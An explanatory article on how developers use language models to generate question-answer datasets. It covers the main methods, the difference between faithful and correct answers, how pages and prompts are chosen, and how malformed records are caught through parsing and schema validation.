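# Generating question-answer data with a large language model: errors, checks and trust

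## What it means for a model to write question-answer data

Question-answer data consists of questions paired with their answers. Developers use it to train and test language models, the programs behind chatbots. People used to write most of this data or gather it from forums and news sites. Now developers often have a language model write it. A program gives the model a web page, stores the few questions and answers the model returns, and moves on to the next page. The largest collections made this way hold more than a billion entries.

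Here is a short page, invented for illustration.

> **Skerrin Lighthouse.** The lighthouse stands at the northern tip of Varn Island. It opened in 1874 and is 31 metres tall. Keepers lived in the tower from its opening until 1986, when an automatic lamp replaced them. Visitors can climb the stairs on Saturdays from May to September.

Suppose that the page contains one mistake. The lighthouse really opened in 1847, and whoever typed the page swapped two digits. A model might write these three pairs from it:

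| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| How tall is the Skerrin Lighthouse? | 31 metres |
| In what year did the Skerrin Lighthouse open? | 1874 |
| Why did the keepers leave the Skerrin Lighthouse in 1986? | An automatic lamp replaced them. |

Each pair becomes a record, which is a set of named fields. The second one could look like this:

```
{
  "id": "skerrin-002",
  "source_page": "Skerrin Lighthouse",
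  "passage": "It opened in 1874 and is 31 metres tall.",
  "question": "In what year did the Skerrin Lighthouse open?",
  "answer": "1874"
}
```

Only the question and the answer are essential, but the source passage can matter a lot. In *FineInstructions*, Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026) complain that earlier datasets are full of questions like "What club does Helen like?", which make sense only alongside the page they came from.

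The prompt, the instructions the model receives with the page, can be short. *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design* (2025) reproduces one. The researchers took 100 long pages from FineWeb, a public collection of web text, and asked OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to write five questions and answers for each page in JSON (the format of the record above). The prompt included the warning "Use only information from SOURCE_TEXT. No hallucinated facts." Two of the five were ordinary questions about the page's topic, and the other three were requests for an email, rap lyrics and a poem. In this kind of data, a "question" can be any request and an "answer" any response to it.

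### What the pairs are for

A developer first pretrains a language model on an enormous body of text, adjusting it repeatedly so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). The model gains most of its knowledge in pretraining, but at this stage it continues text and does not reliably do what a user wants. *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022) gave instructions to the original GPT-3, an OpenAI model with pretraining only, and found that it mostly produced irrelevant and repetitive text and did not stop where it should have.

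Fine-tuning is a second, much smaller round of training on chosen examples. Fine-tuning on requests with good responses produces an instruction-tuned model, one that responds to instructions. Developers normally use such a model to write the question-answer pairs, but a model with only pretraining can also write them. *Genie* (Yehudai, Carmeli and colleagues, 2024) got usable pairs from one such model, Falcon-40B, by putting four worked examples in the prompt.

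This kind of fine-tuning requires question-answer pairs. The training program gives the model a question and corrects its predictions of the answer's tokens, so that the model learns what to produce for similar questions.

Pretraining doesn't require question-answer pairs, but developers add them because they seem to help. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) had small models rewrite web pages in various formats. They then trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model on each result, mixed half and half with ordinary web text, and averaged its scores on twelve benchmarks. Question-answer pairs scored 14.58 and lists of frequently asked questions 14.45, compared with 13.77 for the best ordinary web text. The lists alone scored 13.12. Some of the gain may come from format, since several of the benchmarks consist of questions about a passage,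 and Niklaus and colleagues warn against mistaking a match with the benchmark's format for better data in general. Patel and colleagues pretrained models on pairs alone. On three benchmarks of response quality, these models beat models trained on the same number of tokens from the original pages.

A test set is a collection of questions that developers keep out of training and use to measure a finished model, with the stored answers as the marking key. Many graders are crude. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) lists studies that count a model's answer as right if its word overlap with the stored answer passes some threshold, 0.3 in one study and 0.5 in another. A wrong stored answer therefore lowers a good model's score. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) reports incorrect stored answers in TruthfulQA, a popular test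 of common misconceptions. The HalluLens benchmark includes questions that a program generates afresh from Wikipedia for each evaluation, which makes it harder for them to leak into training data.

### Four practices that often get confused

Published classifications don't help much in telling the methods apart. *HSS-Synth* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sorts earlier work by how much human material goes into it, so a single "semi-automated" group includes methods that rewrite pages, methods that invent questions for existing text and methods that elaborate on human-written instructions. For readers concerned about errors, it is more useful to sort methods by where the question and the answer each come from.

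| Practice | Source of the question | Source of the answer | Result on the Skerrin page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | The page | The page | Nothing, since the page contains no questions |
| Writing from a page | The model | The model, with the page in view | The three pairs above |
| Backtranslation | The model | Existing text | "Write a short visitor's description of the Skerrin Lighthouse", with the page itself as the answer |
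| Generation without a source | The model | The model | The page plays no part |

Even **extraction**, which sounds the safest, can add model-written text to the data. *MAmmoTH2* (Yue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) collected 18 million web documents from sites likely to contain questions with answers, and prompted a model to pick out the pairs or return nothing if there were none. Only 30% of the documents contained any, which yielded about 5 million pairs. Many of the answers had no explanation, so two models then cleaned up the pairs and added the missing reasoning steps. The final dataset has 10 million pairs, which Yue and colleagues describe as "naturally existing", although models wrote an unknown share of the reasoning.

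The lighthouse example shows **writing from a page**. Yehudai and colleagues crawled Wikipedia, stripped out the menus and footers, cut each page into passages and had a model write a question and an answer for each. Patel and colleagues give the model much less freedom. They turned real users' questions into about 18 million templates with blanks, like "How tall is ___?", matched the templates to pages, and had a small model fill in the blanks and choose an answer. At least 80% of each answer must be copied from the page. To save computing, the model outputs only the first and last words of the passage it selects, and an ordinary program pastes in the rest. One run produced about 1.08 billion pairs.

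In **backtranslation**, named after a technique in machine translation, a model writes the question for an existing answer. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, started with 502,133 sections of web pages, each the text under a heading. They fine-tuned a model on 3,200 human-written examples to produce the request from the response, then ran it on every section. Because a person wrote the answer, the model can't make anything up in it, but the question may not fit the answer. Li and colleagues had a model rate every pair on a five-point scale and kept the 41,821 that scored at least 4.5, about 8%. When they trained on the pairs without filtering them first, adding more brought no improvement.

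Peng and colleagues test the fit differently. A model answers the new question without seeing the page, and a checker discards the pair if that answer doesn't match the page's text. The team then found that web text, even after cleaning, made poor answers to train on. Training worked better when a model wrote new answers with the page in view, so the project moved from backtranslation to generating answers from a page.

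In **generation without a source**, the model writes question-answer pairs without being given a text to draw on. Wang and colleagues, who made one of the earliest open datasets that others built on, wrote 175 tasks by hand, showed GPT-3 eight at a time as examples, and collected 52,445 new instructions with responses. *Magpie* (2024) gives an instruction-tuned model no examples, which its subtitle describes as prompting "with nothing". The answers can be true or false, but there is no source text to check them against.

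### Faithful and correct

An answer is *faithful* when the source page supports it, whether or not the page is right. An answer is *correct* when it is true of the world, whether or not the page contains it. All four combinations can come out of the Skerrin page:

| Answer | Faithful | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| The lighthouse is 31 metres tall. | Yes | Yes |
| The lighthouse opened in 1874. | Yes | No |
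| The lighthouse opened in 1847. | No | Yes |
| The lighthouse opened in 1862. | No | No |

The case in the third row can easily occur. Other pages with the right date may have been in the model's pretraining text, and the model produces that date despite the page it was given. Bang and colleagues give a starker example, in which a document places the 2024 Olympics on Mars, the user asks where they took place according to the document, and the model answers Paris. The answer is true but still a hallucination, the field's word for content that a model makes up.

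*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple test for faithfulness. A checker first turns the question and answer into one sentence that stands on its own, because "31 metres" by itself cannot be supported or unsupported. The checker then puts "According to the page" in front and asks whether an ordinary reader would agree. The test does not check whether the answer is true, and Rashkin and colleagues deliberately leave the quality of the source to a separate check.

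The test also accepts answers that require modest inference. Their example is a musician's age when his album came out, which a reader can work out from two dates. On the Skerrin page, the faithful answer to "How long did keepers live in the tower?" is 112 years, a number that appears nowhere in the text. The true figure is 139, so one typing error has now spoiled two pairs, and the wrong date isn't visible in the second.

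Valjakka and colleagues put the distinction into formal terms. Break an answer *a* into separate claims *c*, and let *R* be the reference it faces (in their case the stored answers of a test set). Write *R* ⊨ *c* when *R* gives enough evidence for *c*, *R* ⊭ *c* when it does not, and *R* ⊨ ¬*c* when *R* contradicts *c*. Their two criteria each mark an answer as a hallucination under different conditions:

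- *y*<sub>faith</sub>(*a*, *R*) = 1 if *R* ⊭ *c* for at least one claim *c*.
- *y*<sub>fact</sub>(*a*, *R*) = 1 if, for at least one claim *c*, either *R* ⊨ ¬*c* or *c* is a specific factual claim that is untrue.

An answer can be factually correct but unfaithful to the page if it adds a true detail that the page doesn't mention. For example, the answer to the height question might be "31 metres, with granite walls" when the walls are granite but the page never says so. When people checked the pairs generated by Yehudai and colleagues, they found that some of the details the model had added were true.

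The second criterion counts contradicting the reference as an error. This is reasonable if the reference is right, but web pages can be wrong. With the Skerrin page as the reference, the criterion would reject 1847, the true date. A measure of this kind inherits any mistakes in its reference, so it doesn't fully measure whether answers are true.

Whether a builder needs faithfulness or correctness depends on how the data will be used. A model that will answer questions from users' documents should learn to give 1874 here, because that is the answer in the document, and Valjakka and colleagues accept faithfulness as the proper target for such work. In a test of general knowledge, the same question-answer pair is a defect. Faithfulness is usually easier to check than correctness, since the source page is at hand. Yehudai and colleagues note that a faithfulness check can also serve as a correctness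 check when the source data is trustworthy, which nobody can assume of an arbitrary web page.

### Why models took over, and what scale does to checking

The older way to get such data was to pay people to write it, often crowd workers, who do small tasks over the internet. People are slow and expensive, with an expert's question costing roughly $4.45 and a model's a few cents. Wang and colleagues observed that human-written instruction data leaned towards tasks that were already popular in language research. A model will quickly write about any page it receives. Niklaus and colleagues produced 1.35 billion rewritten samples, totalling 486 billion tokens, in about 14,700 hours of processor time, or some six days on their 100 processors.

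Ten million generated pairs are too many for one person to read. At thirty seconds each, they would take about 83,000 hours, or some forty years of full-time work, with no time to look anything up. Forty people could do it in a year, but that would undo most of the saving from having a model write the pairs.

People instead read a sample and use it to estimate how much of the whole dataset is faulty. Wang and colleagues read 200 of their instructions, each with one response. If 10 of 200 randomly chosen pairs are faulty, the best estimate for the whole dataset is 5%, or half a million faulty pairs in a dataset of ten million. The reader has identified only ten of these, and removing the others requires an automatic filter, which also makes mistakes.

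A model's faults also repeat throughout the data it writes, while a careless crowd worker affects only their own batch. Niklaus and colleagues found that 7,619 of 10,000 math problems from one small model, Qwen 3, began with the same word. That habit is fairly harmless, but a habit of guessing the date when a page doesn't give one could be just as widespread.

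## Choosing the source pages, the model and the prompt

Builders can prevent or cause many errors before the model writes any question-answer pairs. They have to choose the pages, remove menus and advertising, split the text into passages, choose a generator (the model that writes the pairs), write its prompt, and decide how many pairs to take from each passage. Three large projects handled these steps differently.

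WebInstruct, the oldest of these datasets, contains 10 million question-answer pairs that Yue and colleagues extracted from the web in 2024. The models used to build it are long out of date, but the team published pairs from before and after a rewriting step, which makes the errors easy to see. For *NaturalReasoning*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2025) used Meta's Llama 3.3 to rate web documents and write 2.8 million hard questions from the best of them, with no human annotation. For *Nemotron-CC*, Su, Kong and colleagues (2024) at NVIDIA used a much smaller model to turn web pages into pairs for pretraining. Model sizes below are in parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training.

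| | WebInstruct | NaturalReasoning | Nemotron-CC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source pages | 18 million documents, mostly from exam and education sites | Documents that a model rated highly for difficulty and reasoning | The highest-scoring pages of a general web crawl |
| Generator | Qwen, 72 billion parameters | Llama 3.3, 70 billion | Mistral NeMo, 12 billion |
| Pairs requested | Any that the page already contains | One question, with an answer if possible | Up to eight per passage |
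| Permission to return nothing | Yes | Yes | Not in the prompt |

### Selecting pages

A bad choice of page causes two kinds of error. If the page is wrong, an answer that faithfully repeats it will also be wrong, as with the lighthouse's opening date. If the page has little on it, a model that still has to produce questions may invent specific claims that the page doesn't contain.

Yue and colleagues looked for pages that already had questions on them. They trained a small classifier, a program that sorts documents, on 100,000 pages from quiz websites and 100,000 random ones, then ran it over Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They used GPT-3.5 to review about 600,000 of the websites it found and pick some 50,000 that seemed likely to contain questions. They retrained the classifier on pages from those sites, searched again and used GPT-4 to filter the results. Judging whole websites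 takes far less work than judging individual pages, but a site with an exam archive also has contact pages and course adverts, which is probably one reason why 70% of the 18 million documents contained no question-answer pairs.

Yuan and colleagues instead had the model read each document and score whether it contained a question with enough clues to answer it, how difficult the material was, how technically correct it was and how much reasoning it showed. The correctness score is the only attempt in the three projects to keep out false pages. It is a weak check because the model can't look anything up, so it will tend to approve a page that repeats a mistake it learned in pretraining.

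Nemotron-CC relies on general quality scores. Three classifiers rate each page, and the highest rating counts. Su and colleagues combined several classifiers because their ratings differ so much. They ran two popular ones over the same part of Common Crawl, and of the 11.4 million documents that at least one rated as high quality, only 10% got that rating from both. One favours educational text and the other informative text, but neither tests whether a page is true. Taking the highest rating brings in more text, but a poor page can get in if just one classifier overrates it. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA's report on a later model, describes such a case. The team had translated foreign web pages into English and scored them, and found after training had begun that some advertisements and everyday conversations had scored highly.

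The original Nemotron-CC project generated question-answer pairs only from high-scoring pages. The model rewrote low-scoring pages in the style of Wikipedia because they were full of noise and errors, and the team left medium-scoring pages alone. The threshold is worth checking before reusing the pipeline. The version in NVIDIA's current software guide, *Nemotron-CC Pipelines*, sends every page scoring above 11 on a scale of about 0 to 20 to the question-writing step, including pages that the original project classed as medium quality.

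Page quality may not matter much for pretraining. Niklaus and colleagues found that the quality of the pages they rewrote had little effect on the trained model's benchmark scores, as long as they mixed the rewritten text with good ordinary web text. Page quality matters a great deal for a test set, because a false page puts a false answer in the answer key.

### Turning a page into passages

The text of a web page comes with menus, cookie notices, adverts and links to other articles. If these stay in, the generator can write questions about them. A banner for a hotel on Varn Island might produce "How much does a room at the Skerrin Lighthouse cost?", which looks like a good question. Yue and colleagues used hand-written rules to remove this clutter before extracting pairs. A model they had trained on the raw documents gained little.

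Cleaning can also remove too much. Yue and colleagues report that extraction sometimes destroyed formatting that no later step could recover. One of the example questions that Yuan and colleagues published seems to have this problem. It concerns the speed of an asteroid and involves two angles, but question marks appear in place of the angles' symbols, most likely because a program lost the Greek letters when it converted the page to plain text. The prompt required a question with no missing information, but the model couldn't restore symbols that weren't in its input.

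Su and colleagues compared two programs for extracting text, jusText and Trafilatura. They thought the output of the two read equally well, but preferred jusText because it returned about 29% more text that a classifier rated as high quality. That is a sensible reason if the goal is trillions of tokens, but it doesn't show which program leaves fewer adverts in the text. Someone building a smaller dataset would do better to compare fifty extracted pages with the originals.

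The next step is cutting the text into passages. Su and colleagues noticed that the model simplified more and dropped more detail as the input got longer. They therefore cut each page at line breaks into segments of at most 1,000 tokens, including the prompt, and threw away any line too long to fit. NVIDIA's guide also sets a minimum of 30 tokens, which removes stray headings and captions.

Cutting a page into passages can also separate a sentence from the words that explain it. If a program splits the Skerrin page in the middle, one passage might begin "Keepers lived in the tower from its opening until 1986", with the lighthouse's name and opening year left in the other passage. A model given only this passage may write "How long did keepers live in the tower?", which no reader could connect to Skerrin, and may guess the opening year to answer it. Putting the page's title at the top of every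 passage is an easy way to supply the name, and overlapping the passages helps keep details like the opening year with the sentences that need them.

### A prompt, line by line

*When Models Lie, We Learn* (Rykov, Petrushina and colleagues, 2025) includes the prompt used to build PsiloQA, a dataset in 14 languages for training programs that detect hallucinations. The prompt gave GPT-4o a Wikipedia passage and the following instructions, paraphrased here.

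| Instruction | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Write three pairs: easy, medium and hard | Three versions of the same question | The passage may not contain enough for three |
| Ask only what requires knowledge of the passage | Questions that anyone could answer | The model has to guess what people know |
| Return a Python list of three JSON objects | Loose text that a program can't divide into pairs | Python and JSON write some values differently, so the output may follow the wrong rules |
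| Include the fields "question", "answer" and "complexity" | Missing or misnamed fields | There is no instruction for a question without an answer |
| Require no imagination, opinion or reasoning | Answers that nobody can check | It is unclear what should make a question hard |
| Make the facts in the passage sufficient | Questions that need outside knowledge | The answer can still include extra details |
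| Put exactly one question in each question | Double questions with half an answer | Little |
| Make no reference to the passage | "According to the text, ..." | The question may still depend on the passage |
| Use the passage's language | English questions about a French page | Quality may vary between languages |
| In a third of cases, write a long and detailed answer | A dataset of nothing but short phrases | A short passage may not have the details |

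The first line causes the most trouble. One published passage is a single sentence identifying *Things I Carry Around* as the eleventh studio album by the Australian country singer Troy Cassar-Daley. That seems too little material for an easy, a medium and a hard question.

Another passage is about the film director Albert Herman, who worked "mainly on low-budget movies for companies such as Producers Releasing Corporation". GPT-4o's hard question is which company Herman mainly worked for as a director, and its answer is Producers Releasing Corporation. But the passage names that company only as an example, and "mainly" refers to low-budget movies. The pair therefore contains an invented fact, even though every word of the answer is in the passage. GPT-4o may have made this error because it was told to write a hard question.

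The ban on references to the passage didn't fully work either. Rykov and colleagues found that some questions still mentioned the passage or used a pronoun that referred to nothing, so they had to add a filter. The filter's prompt includes the examples "What were the set scores in the final match?" and "Which religious order was the abbey associated with?" Both obey the ban because they don't mention a passage, but neither identifies the match or the abbey. Telling the model to name the person, place or event in every question would address this more directly. Yuan and colleagues came closer to this by requiring a self-contained question that uses as much detail from the original text as possible.

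How much a question's references to its source passage matter depends on how the builder stores the pairs. Su and colleagues append the pairs to the end of the passage they came from, so in the training text "the abbey" appears right after the passage about it. Their prompt therefore doesn't ban such references. If someone later keeps only the pairs, some of the questions will stop making sense.

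### Permission to return nothing

A prompt should let the model return nothing when a page has no suitable material for a question-answer pair. Yue and colleagues did this. Otherwise, they would have asked the model for pairs from every contact page and advert in their collection, and we cannot know how many it would have invented.

Yuan and colleagues let their model return an empty string for the question if the document can't support one, and for the answer if the document has no correct solution. As a result, 18% of the finished questions, about half a million, have no reference answer. These blanks are useful because they show where the document didn't settle the question. But anyone who uses the data has to know this, or they will mistake the blanks for faults or, worse, train a model on them as answers.

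The Nemotron-CC prompt gives no such permission. Su and colleagues instruct the model to ask varied questions and suggest six kinds, which are yes-or-no, open-ended, multiple choice, comparison, reading comprehension and problem-solving. They also tell it to focus on facts and concrete details, write plain text, and label each question and answer so that a program can separate them. Asking for variety is useful because models readily repeat themselves, but some pages don't contain enough material for it. The Skerrin page describes only one lighthouse, so a model writing a question that compares two heights has to get the second from somewhere else.

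The prompt tells the model to provide "the correct answers" but not to take them only from the passage, even though the same project's prompt for condensing a page forbids adding anything new. Su and colleagues did not check the results for accuracy or faithfulness, so the effect of this omission is unknown. One of their few published examples is slightly off because the question asks for a year and the answer is "January 1, 2016".

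### How many pairs to take from each passage

The more questions a builder wants from a passage, the less material there is for each. Su and colleagues let the model write up to eight, shuffle them, and keep a number that depends on the length of the passage. NVIDIA's *synthetic.nemotron_cc*, the documentation of the code for this step, gives the rule. For a passage of *t* tokens and a setting *m*, the program keeps a random number of pairs between 1 and

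⌊*m* × *t* / 150⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. With *m* at its default of 1, a passage of 600 tokens keeps at most four pairs and one of 100 tokens keeps one. In NVIDIA's *nemotron cc*, which documents a newer version, the default maximum is 10. If the formula is otherwise the same, the limit reaches eight pairs at just 120 tokens and hardly restricts anything after that.

The cap stops short passages from filling the dataset with near-duplicates. It does much less to reduce invented facts, because it applies after the model has written its questions. The prompt still asks for up to eight questions about a 40-token passage, and the one kept is chosen at random, so it may well be a bad one. It is better to put the limit in the prompt, for example by asking for one question per hundred words and allowing fewer.

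### When a second model rewrites the pairs

Qwen-72B and a version of Mixtral tidied up WebInstruct's extracted pairs and added missing reasoning. The number of pairs doubled at this step, probably because each model produced its own version of most of them. If so, a wrong answer on a web page usually appears in the dataset twice.

People compared 50 random rewritten pairs with the originals to see whether rewriting helped. Rewriting had improved 78% of the pairs and added invented content to 10%. Yue and colleagues call this a low error rate, but 10% is only five pairs, and a sample that small is compatible with a true rate of about 3% to 22%. In a dataset of 10 million pairs, that would be about 300,000 to 2.2 million with invented content.

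In one published example of these errors, a student asks which economic curve would shift if Congress went to war against Canada. The rewritten answer attributes a fall in American exports to American tariffs, which are taxes on imports, not exports. The team lists this example as a failure.

Some of the examples the team lists as successes are more worrying. One extracted question asks which of four remarks is *not* biased language, and the answer given is "I think I've been gypped." That is almost certainly wrong, since the word comes from "Gypsy" and dictionaries mark it as offensive. The rewriting model was asked to explain the answer, so it wrote a paragraph arguing that the remark doesn't target any specific group. The new pair keeps the wrong answer and adds an argument for it, which is a general danger of asking a model to explain an answer it has been given.

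In another listed success, the original answer names four properties used to classify minerals, and the rewritten answer adds crystal form, density and chemical composition. The additions are true, but they came from the model's training data. They are useful to a builder who wants complete answers, but a builder who needs every answer to match its source page should leave out the rewriting step or limit it to fixing format.

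### How large a generator to use

Extra knowledge is of limited use to a model that writes from a page, because the facts are in front of it. Su and colleagues gave this as their reason for choosing a fairly small one. Niklaus and colleagues put the idea to a controlled test in 2026. They had five sizes of Google's Gemma 3 rewrite the same web pages with the same prompt, trained new models of four sizes on the results, and averaged their benchmark scores:

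| Size of the trained model | Generator: 270 million | 1 billion | 4 billion | 12 billion | 27 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 million | 10.96 | 12.14 | 11.50 | 11.49 | 11.50 |
| 1.2 billion | 13.80 | 15.31 | 15.06 | 14.68 | 14.76 |
| 2.9 billion | 13.80 | 15.97 | 14.75 | 16.40 | 15.72 |
| 6.2 billion | 14.39 | 16.85 | 16.69 | 17.06 | 16.69 |

The smallest generator is clearly worse than the rest. Above 1 billion parameters, results do not improve steadily with size, and the largest generator never has the best score. The scores in the third row fall and then rise by more than a point for no obvious reason, so differences of that size may be due to chance.

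The prompt mattered more. With the 1-billion-parameter generator and the same pages, scores ranged from 11.81 for a prompt to restate a page's knowledge in textbook style to 15.31 for a prompt to turn it into a math problem. *BeyondWeb* (2025) also suggests that the make-up of the data can matter a lot, since a 3-billion-parameter model trained on its rewritten web text beat most of the 8-billion-parameter models trained on the same number of tokens from other datasets.

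The one exception to the rule about size was Guided Rewrite, a prompt that has the model reason and plan before it writes. Its scores rose from 13.72 with the 1-billion-parameter generator to 14.58 with the 4-billion one. Niklaus and colleagues suspect that small models struggle to follow so many steps. Small models could also struggle with a prompt like PsiloQA's, which has ten instructions.

These results are good evidence that generating pretraining data doesn't require a frontier model, but much weaker evidence about errors. The prompt in the table asked for math word problems, and the scores measure the trained models' performance. Nobody counted the false statements each generator produced. A 1-billion-parameter model might invent twice as many facts as a 27-billion-parameter one without visibly affecting these benchmarks. Anyone building a test set, or fine-tuning a model to answer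 from documents, should run two or three generators on a few hundred of their own pages and compare the errors.

A stronger model is also worth paying for when the answer is not on the source page. Yuan and colleagues had Llama 3.3 write a full solution to each of their questions, which takes ability in physics or law. In one subset of 12,349 questions with reference answers, its solution agreed with the reference for 7,646, or 62%. For the rest, the solution or the reference must be wrong or incomplete, but the comparison doesn't show which.

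NVIDIA has continued to use modest-sized generators. Its *Nemotron-Pre-Training-Dataset-v1 Release*, from August 2025, includes the successor to Nemotron-CC, which adds newer web pages and a newer generator, Qwen3-30B-A3B. That model has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion per token. The older Mistral NeMo still generated about 65% of the synthetic tokens in the new version. Old pairs also stay in use for years. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) lists all 499.5 billion tokens of the original question-answer set among the model's training data, and the developers used them twice.

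### Translating the pairs

For the 2025 release, NVIDIA also translated English pairs into 15 languages, which added 558 billion tokens. An alternative is to have the generator write new pairs from pages in each language. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) compares the two approaches by continuing a model's pretraining with half of the data taken from one multilingual source at a time. The translated pairs gave the highest average score across eight languages, ahead of pairs written from Wikipedia articles in those languages. Both did much better than ordinary multilingual web text.

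The comparison doesn't quite isolate the effect of translation, because the English pairs came from the wider web and the others from Wikipedia. Translation also has drawbacks that may not show up in benchmark scores. It copies each invented fact in an English pair into every other language, it can add mistakes of its own, and anyone checking a translated answer has to go back to an English page. It therefore makes sense to filter the English pairs first and translate only those that pass.

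### Licences

A generator's licence can restrict what people do with its output, including training other models on it. The restriction can also affect the use of tools trained on that output. Su and colleagues tested a well-known classifier for educational pages but left it out of their final pipeline because its developers had trained it on ratings from Llama 3. They did so even though they had not planned to use any text from Llama. NVIDIA's current guide nevertheless uses that classifier in its sample code, with Llama 3.3 as the generator, so anyone who copies the code should read Meta's terms first.

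A dataset with a permissive licence may still carry obligations from the models that generated it. NVIDIA's agreement for the 2025 release allows training of any model, including commercial ones. The same page lists more than a dozen models used to write the data, with a warning that anyone who distributes a model trained on it may have to meet the requirements of the Qwen and DeepSeek licences. Builders can store the generator's name and version in every record. Then, if one model's terms become a problem, or its pairs turn out to contain more fabrications than the others, they can find and remove that model's pairs.

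## Missing values and malformed fields

A program can find some faults without interpreting the text. The examples below, from the Skerrin page, break a dataset's rule that every record should have a question and an answer, both stored as text.

| Fault | What ends up in the file |
|---|---|
| Truncated JSON | `{"question": "Why did the keepers leave in 1986?", "answer": "An automatic la` |
| Broken JSON (no comma) | `{"question": "How tall is the Skerrin Lighthouse?" "answer": "31 metres"}` |
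| Absent field labels | `["How tall is the Skerrin Lighthouse?", "31 metres"]` |
| Empty answer | `{"question": "Who designed the Skerrin Lighthouse?", "answer": ""}` |
| Placeholder | `{"question": "Who designed the Skerrin Lighthouse?", "answer": "N/A"}` |
| Refusal stored as an answer | `{"question": "How tall is the Skerrin Lighthouse?", "answer": "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that."}` |
| Two pairs merged | `{"question": "How tall is the Skerrin Lighthouse?", "answer": "31 metres Question: When did it open? Answer: 1874"}` |
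| Wrong data type | `{"question": "In what year did the Skerrin Lighthouse open?", "answer": 1874}` |
| Duplicate | The height pair, stored twice |

A value can look right and still have the wrong data type. In a text field, 1874 needs quotation marks or it will be read as a number. Some programs will convert the number to text, and others will stop with an error. Storing a phone number as a number also removes any leading zeros.

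Some models break the format much more often than others. In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) had 21 models answer questions in JSON about 5,000 texts. Nineteen produced unreadable JSON less than 2% of the time, including six that never did, but GPT-OSS 20B did so on 13.2% of the texts. Even a 1% failure rate would put 100,000 unreadable records in a dataset of ten million.

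Deleting every unreadable output tends to discard the pages with the most information. For *HUGO-CS* (2026), OpenAI's o4-mini read 3,347 papers on cold spraying, a way of coating metal, and filled in 144 fields for each experiment it found. Unreadable outputs were most common among the longest outputs, which described the most experiments. People went back to the 37 affected papers and recovered 261 experiments by hand.

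### Why a field is empty

An empty answer can have three causes, and each needs a different repair. In this table, "parser" means the program that splits the model's output into fields.

| Cause | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The page doesn't give the answer | "Who designed the Skerrin Lighthouse?" | Drop the question, or store "not stated" on purpose |
| The generator failed to fill the field | "How tall is the lighthouse?" has a blank answer, though the page gives 31 metres | Generate the pair again |
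| The parser lost the answer | The model wrote "Ans: 31 metres" and the parser looks for "Answer:" | Fix the parser and rerun it on the saved outputs |

If the page doesn't contain the missing information, asking the model again gives it another chance to make something up. If the parser caused the error, generating everything again costs money, and the parser will lose the same answers. Builders should therefore save the model's raw output, at least until they have checked the parsed records.

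Parsers can easily lose text. NVIDIA's code for cleaning up lists of facts skips an opening line that has no bullet point, treating it as an introduction. If the model omits the bullet on the first fact, the code drops that fact. The code also joins related lines to rebuild multi-line entries, so a missing bullet further down could merge two entries.

In HUGO-CS, some values had slightly wrong field names, such as `Laser_PWR_Value` for `Laser_Power_Value`. A program compared each unexpected name with the names of the missing fields and moved the value to the matching field if their similarity was at least 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. This repaired 78 experiments from 36 papers. Another 40 papers still had missing or unexpected fields, and people relabelled them.

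Failures can also have two causes at once. *STEMGym* (2026), a benchmark for operating electron microscopes, found that its parser was rejecting some complete JSON from GPT-5 mini. Nearly every output still failed after the parser was repaired and the model was run again. Most were empty or cut off because the model was limited to 1,024 output tokens, and every retry failed the same way.

Recording null fields separately from missing ones helps a builder find out why a value is absent. A model probably outputs a null when it finds no answer on the page, while a missing field is more likely to be a mistake. *ExtractBench* (2026), a benchmark for extracting data from documents, distinguishes a field with a value, a field explicitly set to null, and a field missing from the output. Another benchmark of the same name, *ExtractBench* (2026), scores a null and a missing field identically, which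 is reasonable for grading a finished extraction.

The worst way to mark a missing value is with a placeholder that looks like an answer. *SO-Bench* (2025) tests how well models extract data from images. Its prompt tells them to put "#" in a text field they can't fill, which is easy to find later. But if the field has a fixed list of options, the prompt tells them to enter the first one, which is indistinguishable from a real answer.

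### Schema validation and retries

A schema is a machine-readable description of the fields a record must have and the values each can take. Here is one for the lighthouse records:

```
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "question": {"type": "string", "minLength": 10},
    "answer": {"type": "string", "minLength": 1}
  },
  "required": ["question", "answer"],
  "additionalProperties": false
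}
```

The minimum length of 1 rejects an empty answer, and the last line rejects any extra fields. Builders typically use a schema as follows:

1. They put it in the prompt and ask the model to return only JSON.
2. A parser turns the output into fields.
3. A validator compares the fields with the schema and lists the violations.
4. If there are any, the program sends the list to the model and asks it to try again.
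5. After a fixed number of failures, the program sets the output aside for someone to look at.

Verma (2026), in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, ran this loop on nine OpenAI and Anthropic models, allowing three retries. The models answered questions in three steps, each with its own schema, rather than writing question-answer pairs. About 76% of first attempts were valid, and with retries 948 of 973 runs completed all three steps. One model, Claude Haiku 4.5, produced 878 of the 1,126 failures. The three GPT-5.6 models failed on 3.5% to 5.3% of attempts.

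The most common failure, at 60% of the total, was JSON wrapped in a code fence, the backticks that chatbots put around code. The parser accepted only bare JSON. Removing the fence is easy, but only 48% of the fenced outputs were valid without it. Nearly all of the others had a field that was too long.

Code fences made the retries less effective. Haiku put a fence around all 475 of its first attempts, and the resulting error message covered only the JSON syntax. Haiku had to remove the fence before the validator could report a length error. It ran out of attempts 24 times, and each time its first output had already broken the same length limit. Verma suggests removing the fence before validating, so that the first error message covers the real problem, but did not test whether this helps.

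Some length limits were also too tight. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote several answers of 417 to 500 characters where the limit was 400. When Verma checked the same outputs against higher limits, all 18 of the model's length failures passed. Looking at a few hundred outputs before choosing a limit would avoid this.

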